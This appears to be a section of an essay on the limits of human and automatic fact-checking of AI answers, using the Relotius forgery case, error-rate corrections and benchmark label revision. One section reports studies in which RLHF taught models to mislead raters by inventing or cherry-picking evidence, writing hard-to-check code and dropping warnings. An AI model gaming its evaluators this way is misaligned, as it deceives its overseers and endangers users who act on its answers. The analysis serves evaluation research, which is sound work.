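The checkers' approval of the stories also reassured other people. A television team from the same company went to Iraq to film a boy from one of Relotius's stories, who had supposedly been sent on a suicide mission with his brother. They found that the boy had a different name from the one in the story, was in a different prison and was probably not the other boy's brother. Relotius explained the differences away, and the team didn't pursue them, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the story.

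Errors copied from published sources can mislead checkers, as in a 2015 story by Relotius about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The shell was real, but he apparently took many of the details from British newspapers, including the false claim that it was still live when she called the police. A checker who searched for that detail would have found it in print. A reader nevertheless spotted problems with the story through simple Google searches and wrote to the editors, but said nobody replied. When Der Spiegel finally asked Rawlins, she said the story contained the same errors as the newspaper articles.

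### Who has to prove it?

One view is that whoever makes a claim should support it, so a scorer should count a claim with no accessible source against the model. An AI system can produce a plausible sentence about liver tests in a second, while a checker might need weeks to find out whether anyone ran them. If scorers don't penalize such inventions, scoring will not discourage models from producing them. The argument is stronger for AI systems than for reporters, because a chatbot has usually witnessed nothing itself, so any true claim it makes should have a source.

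The opposing view is that a scorer shouldn't call a claim false without evidence against it. In the example of 100 claims, counting the 15 no-source claims as false catches six errors and penalises nine true statements. This approach mostly penalises true claims about small towns, recent events and subjects few people write about, as well as correct conclusions only an expert could draw.

It also changes what a model learns to write. Consider an answer in which 16 of 20 claims, or 80%, have support. Adding a fact about a village's history that is 95% likely to be true, but that a search would confirm only 30% of the time, lowers the score on average to 16.3 out of 21, or about 78%. Adding a widely documented claim that is only 85% likely to be true, but that a search would always confirm if true, raises the average score slantly to 16.85 out of 21, or about 80.2%. Training on this score therefore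 favors the second claim, although it is three times as likely to be false.

Both views seem right about different questions. Measuring how often a model is wrong requires finding out how many of the 15 claims are false, which no rule about the burden of proof can do. But when deciding whether the answer should have stated something as plain fact, the burden belongs with the model, at least when a reader might act on it. A patient with liver disease can't safely rely on sentence 4 even if it is true.

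The model could also have written "The maker says its internal tests found no effect on the liver, but it hasn't published them." A checker can look for the maker's statement, and the patient knows how much weight to give it. Failing to find that statement anywhere is much better evidence that the model invented the claim than failing to find the unpublished tests.

### Reporting, showing and asking

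The simplest remedy is to label no-source claims separately and report them as their own category. From "80 supported, 5 refuted, 15 with no source", a reader can work out that the error rate is between 5% and 20%. People can apply such labels fairly consistently. When Song and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 50 claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, all three agreed on 82% of them. Automatic checkers had more difficulty, and the language models that the researchers tested in 2024 did worse with three labels than with two. That may be a reason to merge the labels for a particular analysis, but the published data should keep the original labels.

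Suppose checkers find that 5% of claims are false and can't find an accessible source for another 15%. The error rate is then between 5% and 20%, though a developer could still quote only the 5%. To narrow this range, checkers can take a random sample of the no-source claims and investigate them much further by paying for articles, searching archives and consulting specialists. If 12 out of 30 turn out to be false, the estimated error rate is 5% plus 40% of 15%, which is 11%. The sample is small, so the plausible range is roughly 8% to 14%. Claims that checkers still can't settle will widen the range again.

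Der Spiegel's inquiry proposed something similar for its own stories. Each week a random number generator would pick a page of the magazine, and the checkers would ask the author of that story for notes, recordings, photographs and the contact details of the people in it. Somebody like Relotius would know that discovery was only a matter of time. (The inquiry also proposed that one random story a week should get no check at all, so that writers wouldn't become lazy.)

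The second remedy is to make the model show its source, with a link and the passage it relies on. For sentence 4, the model would then have to produce the tests, attribute the claim to the maker or leave it out. The inquiry similarly asked reporters to document their research fully, above all when nobody else can check it, and to have two independent sources for important factual claims. Huang and colleagues point out that checking a claim only against its cited source is limited, because the source itself may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

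A source can also be fake. When his editors confronted him, Relotius showed them an email that seemed to prove he had spoken to a man in one of his stories. He had altered it, and the editors found the original only when they opened his email account. To show how easy such forgery was, Moreno had a friend create an email address one digit different from a supposed source's and send the newsroom an absurd message from it. Checkers should get the source themselves instead of accepting a copy from whoever made the claim. For an AI answer, this means opening the link instead of relying on the quotation.

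Asking the person concerned can settle private claims that no search will reach. Moreno did this with Chris Maloof, whom Relotius had portrayed as a tattooed member of a border militia. Maloof said that they had never met and held his untattooed hands up to the camera. One of the editors still doubted the video, because he didn't know what the men in it had been offered or had to hide. The people who know the facts often have a stake in them, and a drug maker whose tests had found liver damage might give the same answer as one whose tests were clean. For sentence 4, the checker would do better to ask the regulator or the doctors who ran the trial. Asking takes days for a single claim, so it makes sense only for the few no-source claims that could hurt somebody.

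## How the missed errors distort the gold standard

Checkers could ask the regulator about the liver tests in the Velorin answer, but they can't do that for each of the thousands of claims in a gold standard. Most gold labels come from routine checking, which catches a wrong date far more often than a missing warning. It therefore makes sense to treat a gold standard as a measuring instrument with a separate sensitivity for each type of error.

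Suppose that each answer contains at most one error and that raters never reject a correct answer. If $p_t$ is the share of answers with an error of type $t$, and $Se_t$ is the raters' sensitivity to that type, the error rate they report is

$$q = \sum_t p_t \, Se_t$$

The true error rate is the sum of the $p_t$ alone. Two groups of errors are enough to show the consequences. Sensitivity is 0.9 for stated errors and 0.2 for hard errors (omissions, misleading implied claims, false linking claims and false no-source claims).

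Both numbers are assumptions. The first is generous, since the DeepFact specialists caught between 53% and 73% of seeded errors unaided. Nobody has measured the second for people using assisted verification. The nearest figure comes from *IatroBench*, where a lenient rubric led an automatic evaluator to report harm in only 13% of the answers where a stricter evaluator had found harmful omissions.

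Raters can agree often and still miss many errors. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently review 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. For 90% of the conversations, they agreed on whether anything had gone wrong. But one flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common, so the second reviewer caught only about half of what the first did. In seven of their eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Agreement was high mainly because in most conversations neither reviewer noticed a defect.

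### Ranking models

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers from each of two models.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated errors | 100 | 60 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 150 |
| True error rate | 15% | 21% |
| Stated errors that raters catch | 90 | 54 |
| Hard errors that raters catch | 10 | 30 |
| Reported error rate | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Model B looks better, although it is wrong 40% more often. With 1,000 answers per model, the gap between 10.0% and 8.4% could easily be chance, and a careful researcher might call it a tie. Collecting 10,000 answers per model would rule out chance as an explanation and make the same researcher confident that the worse model was better.

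Missed errors make the absolute error rates wrong but don't change the rankings if the models have the same mix of errors. For example, a model with 80 stated errors and 40 hard ones has the same two-to-one mix as model A, so raters catch two-thirds of the errors in both and rank the two correctly. When the mixes differ, the same raters can get the ranking wrong. They catch only 40% of model B's errors, so their sensitivity is 1.67 times as high for A as for B. B's true error rate is only 1.4 times as high as A's, so raters wrongly rank B as more accurate. This happens whenever the ratio of sensitivities is larger than the ratio of true error rates.

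Real models don't always make the same mix of errors. Llama and Tulu swapped places in the ranking once Chiang and Lee's annotators counted merging different people as an error. Differences in style probably have a similar effect, because a model that writes short, cautious answers has fewer chances to state something false and more chances to leave something out. Comparing two versions of one model with similar training is fairly safe, unlike comparing a terse model with a talkative one. Some decisions depend on the error rate as well as the ranking. A hospital deciding whether to use model A at all needs to know that it is wrong 15% of the time, even if A is the best model available.

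### Ranking automatic checkers

Developers also use gold labels to choose automatic checkers. Suppose that 60 of 200 answers contain a stated error, 40 contain a hard error and 100 contain none. At the same sensitivities, raters flag 54 of the answers with stated errors and 8 of those with hard errors, and their verdicts become the gold labels. Two programs then check the same answers. One is perfect, and the other detects every stated error but no hard ones.

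| | Perfect checker | Checker that detects only stated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Agreement with the gold labels | 81% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

The perfect checker disagrees with the gold labels on the 38 errors that the raters missed, and each of these catches counts as a false alarm. The weaker checker disagrees on only 14 answers, six with stated errors that the raters missed and eight with hard errors that the raters caught. On another 32 answers with hard errors, the weaker checker and the raters are both wrong, but these answers count as successes because the verdicts match. A developer who chose the checker with the higher agreement would therefore choose the weaker one.

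Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. In the 1990s, laboratories compared new chlamydia tests, which amplify the bacterium's DNA, with cell culture, which misses many infections. When a new test found an infection that culture had missed, the comparison counted it as a false positive. Many laboratories therefore retested only the samples on which the two tests disagreed, a practice known as discrepant analysis. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised this practice in *The Lancet* in 1996 because it favours the new test.

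Researchers who review only the disagreements between an AI checker and human labels do the same thing. In the example, a flawless review of the disagreements would raise the perfect checker's measured accuracy to 100% and the weaker one's to 96%. This would correct the ranking, but the weaker checker's score would be 16 points too high because nobody reviewed the 32 errors that both it and the human labels missed.

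A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between checkers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic checkers on human-labelled claims from 11 datasets, one of which they split into four to make 14. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The top two were Bespoke-7B, a small specialised model, with 77.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%. Yet on five of the 14 datasets, both rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while for Bespoke-7B the two rates were nearly reversed.

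These differences lead to very different ratings of the systems that wrote the text. In one set of dialogue summaries, people had marked 19.2% of a system's claims as unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo marked 6.3% and another small checker, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, marked 31.4%, although the two had almost identical balanced accuracy on that dataset (68.5% and 68.8%). Rankings of the systems were somewhat more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-7B misjudged 20%, but nearly always by finding a clear difference where the human labels showed none, or the reverse. They hardly ever put the worse system clearly ahead.

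All these comparisons assume that the human labels are right, as Godbole and Jia acknowledge. In a set of answers by Llama-2-70B-chat, people marked 3.6% of the claims as unsupported, while the five checkers marked between 21.0% and 32.3%. Either the checkers share a bias or the raters missed many errors, and agreement figures don't show which. A shared bias seems the likelier explanation for much of the gap, because the researchers found that the checkers tend to reject true claims that paraphrase the source heavily and to accept false ones that copy most of its wording. Agreement among similar judges, whether programs or people, is weak evidence that they are right.

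Seeded errors avoid dependence on raters, but they favour whichever checkers suit the errors the researchers planted. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 reference answers to questions that people had typed into Google. An AI model paraphrased each answer, then replaced its facts with false ones in four steps, until only about 20% of the facts were left. The researchers measured how closely the scores from several automatic methods followed the damage. A method that splits an answer into claims and compares them with the reference did best, with a correlation of −0.87 between damage and score (−1 would be perfect). Its average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2. AI models that judged each answer as a whole had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74.

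This is good evidence that claim-splitting tracks the number of stated errors. But all the planted errors were swapped facts, so the study didn't test the checkers on the hard types. Claim-splitting performed at chance when Zheng and colleagues reordered true events. The number of wrong facts is also a weak guide to harm. One of the questions is who the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged answers get dates wrong and call the Fourth of July "an unofficial event", but they still name the British, and only the last names the Spanish.

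### Training on the labels

The missed errors matter more when human verdicts are used as the reward in training. At the sensitivities above, a correct answer always passes, an answer with a hard error passes 80% of the time, and an answer with a stated error passes 10% of the time. A model that can find the correct answer still does best by giving it, but if it can't, replacing a stated error with a hard one makes its answer eight times as likely to pass. Models A and B could be the same model before and after such training. The measured error rate would fall from 10.0% to 8.4% while the true rate rose from 15% to 21%.

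Even less pressure is enough to cause omissions. If raters don't look for the blood-thinner warning and slightly prefer shorter or more encouraging answers, training will tend to remove the warning.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed something close to this with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reward for answers came from a model trained to imitate human judgements, and the reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which matched how people checked programs in a pilot. They then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. These raters had no AI help, so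 the results don't describe assisted verification.

After training, raters approved the outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, depending on the setup, but the outputs were barely more correct. The table shows the raters' sensitivity to wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by judgements on the same task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
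| Questions, rewarded by general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, rewarded by two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The trained question-answering model misled raters partly by inventing or cherry-picking evidence, arguing more consistently for wrong answers and hiding causal fallacies better. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so raters relied on testing them, and wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled raters far less often. The effect therefore seems to come more from the imperfect reward than from training in general. The raters were rushed, and the models are very small by current standards, so the size of the drop may not carry over to specialists with search tools.

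Later work is consistent with this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on human-style feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase, but the model also produced more paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims on the Marketplace benchmark. Paltering and unverified claims closely resemble two of the hard types. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains theoretically how preference data can lead to a similar drift towards uncritical agreement with users.

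These experiments also suggest that sensitivity depends on the model being checked as well as on the raters. Wen and colleagues recruited raters in the same way for the models before and after training. The raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs but caught far fewer errors. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong before and after training, and sensitivity falls from 59% to 35%. With no false alarms, the reported error rate falls from 29.5% to 17.5%, although the model has not improved.

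### Correcting the error rates

If researchers know how sensitive their raters are, they can work backwards from the reported error rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the raters' sensitivity $Se$ and their specificity $Sp$, which is the share of correct answers that they accept. The answers that raters flag are the errors they catch plus the correct answers they wrongly reject:

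$$q = p \, Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for the true error rate $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Today this correction is usually applied to AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both explain how to estimate the two quantities from a smaller set of items with true labels. In practice, those labels usually come from people. If people miss omissions, the corrected figure will leave them out too, because it estimates what human raters would have reported. Correcting the human labels requires seeded errors.

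The formula gives the correct error counts in the example when applied to each type of error separately. With no false alarms, it reduces to dividing the number of errors found by the sensitivity. Model A has 90/0.9 = 100 stated errors and 10/0.2 = 50 hard ones, and model B has 54/0.9 = 60 and 30/0.2 = 150. This requires raters to record which type of error they found, but many gold standards keep only a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. Dividing the models' measured error rates of 10.0% and 8.4% by one overall sensitivity would not help, because it would leave them in the same order.

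In practice, the sensitivities are uncertain. If researchers plant 50 hard errors and raters catch 10, the estimated sensitivity is 20%, but the plausible range is roughly 11% to 33%. Model B's corrected error rate could then be from about 15% to 33%. The ranking is less uncertain, because model B comes out worse than model A as long as the estimated sensitivity to hard errors is below 50%. Even a rough correction is therefore better than none here.

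False alarms make the formula much less reliable. Suppose raters catch 20% of hard errors and wrongly report a hard error in 2% of the answers that don't contain one. For model A, where 5% of answers have a hard error, they would flag 2.9% of answers, and about two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. The formula gives the correct 5% if the researchers know the false alarm rate is 2%, but it gives 10% if they believe the rate is 1%. False alarms are especially likely for no-source claims if raters count them all as false.

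The denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flags correct and incorrect answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier epidemiological work showing that the uncertainty of the corrected figure grows with $1/J^2$, and that the correction can make an estimate worse. If raters flag 2% of answers with an omission and 2% of answers without one, J is zero, and the flags carry no information about how common omissions are. The formula then divides by zero, so it is sensible to report the rate of that type of error as "unknown".

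Zhang, Wang and Lei describe a real case of this kind, in which the automatic quality gate for the ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversation rounds, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The formula can't turn zero flags into a positive estimate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate, which is right in their case but too strong as a general rule. If a gate caught 20% of defects, zero flags over 100 rounds would suggest that fewer than about 15% of rounds had a defect. Zero flags were uninformative in their case because the gate could flag a round only when the agent failed to reply or broke a fixed rule.

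In a larger set of 220 rounds, the AI judge attached to the same system wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no category for such problems. Human raters could have the same difficulty. A rater who notices the missing blood-thinner warning has nowhere to record it if the form asks only whether each claim is supported. Adding a box for omissions would take very little effort, but it would help only with the omissions that raters notice.

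When a gate does flag some rounds, the same researchers show how much the correction depends on its inputs. With an apparent error rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. They had not measured specificity and treat the result as only a rough indication.

The choice of calibration data matters just as much. Godbole and Jia used the formula, under the name "adjusted counts", to correct the error rates that Bespoke-7B estimated for six AI systems. They measured Bespoke-7B's sensitivity and false alarms on one system and applied the results to the other five. On a set of news summaries, people had found only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims to be unsupported. Calibrating on that model raised the average mistake in the other systems' estimated error rates from 4.5 percentage points to 65.6. Calibrating on Llama-2-70B-chat,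 with 4.8% unsupported, reduced it from 3.5 points to 2.1. A model that makes few errors gives researchers too few from which to measure sensitivity. Seeding helps here because researchers can plant as many errors of each type as they need.

Sensitivity can also differ between the models being compared, and then a shared correction fails. Fiedler tested AI judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using one correction for both models can reverse the comparison, and in one of the two subjects it gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. In simulations with a true gap of five points between the models, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each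 model, which loses much of the saving from a shared correction. The same advice applies to human raters, since those in the 2024 experiment were much less sensitive to errors by the trained models.

### Do seeded errors resemble natural ones?

A correction based on seeded errors works only as well as those errors resemble natural ones. Seeded errors can be easier to catch because, when a program changes only one date in a paragraph, the new date may contradict the next sentence. Gharsallah and colleagues report that some of their edits introduced such contradictions. In the independence example, one version has Congress adopting the declaration on August 5 after voting for it "two days earlier, on July 2".

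Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, as in the tests by OpenAI and Litvak, who both tried to screen out easy errors. Natural errors also become harder to catch if training teaches a model which mistakes get past raters.

If raters catch 40% of the seeded hard errors but only 20% of the natural ones, the corrected error rates are 12.5% for model A and 13.5% for model B. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from six points to one. If the seeded errors are instead harder than the natural ones, and raters catch only 10% of them, the corrected rates are 20% and 36%, and both models look worse than they are. Researchers could reduce this problem by seeding with errors that earlier audits found in real answers. Those audits will have missed some errors, though, so the ones they found are probably easier to catch on average.

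Litvak also points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories, while natural errors may cluster in the categories that AI reviewers handle worst. One possible remedy is to have the best systems look for errors in real papers, sort what they find by type, and divide each count by the catch rate for that type. If the systems catch 10% of a type, each error found stands for ten. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with no false alarms. As Litvak says, it fails for types that no system can catch, such as the seven deletions that every system missed, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero.

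### Revising the gold labels

Another response is to let the labels change, as in the DeepFact audits. If the labels are fixed, their errors keep penalising every model that gets those items right. Revising labels can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed, so developers have to rescore every model on the same version before comparing them. Huang and colleagues publish versioned labels with the reasons for each one, and tie each reported result to a version.

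The main danger is that the labels drift towards the judgments of the AI checkers that challenge them. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can "subtly tune the benchmark" to a challenger's reasoning style or search habits. This could happen with the 200 answers above, 162 of which have correct gold labels. A checker that detects only stated errors disputes 14 labels, six correctly and eight incorrectly. If the auditor accepted valid and mistaken challenges at the same rates as the DeepFact specialists did in their first audit, the auditor would correct about five labels and introduce one error. The gold standard's accuracy would rise from 81% to 83%, but it would catch 7 of the 40 hard errors instead of 8.

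Now suppose the auditor is another AI system with the same blind spot, and it accepts all 14 challenges. The gold labels then include every stated error and none of the hard ones. They are right 80% of the time, slightly less than before, but the challenger agrees with them on every item, so its developers would report a perfect score.

Hidden test claims, the usual safeguard, would not reveal these missed errors if they contain only stated errors. Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on AI auditors for updates, with periodic expert checks, until accuracy on the hidden claims reaches 100%. In the example, the labels would reach that target with all 40 hard errors still marked as correct. DeepFact's hidden claims include faulty reasoning but no omissions.

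The researchers also require a new expert audit once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed, or about 47 of their 944 claims. They tried a stricter rule that accepted a change only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed to it. This raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 86% to 88% in the second round of audits, but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The stricter rule blocks some good changes as well as bad ones, and it doesn't correct errors that nobody disputes.

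Catching errors of that kind requires different challengers. One might look only for omissions and another only for faulty inferences. Researchers could also seed the hidden tests with every type of error and publish the sensitivity to each.

They could also re-examine a random sample of the labels that no checker has disputed. After the stated-error checker challenges 14 labels, 32 of the remaining 186 (17%) are wrong. A sample of 30 would contain about five wrong labels, enough to show that the gold standard has a problem. The people re-examining the sample would have to work differently from the original raters, or they would probably miss most of the five errors again.
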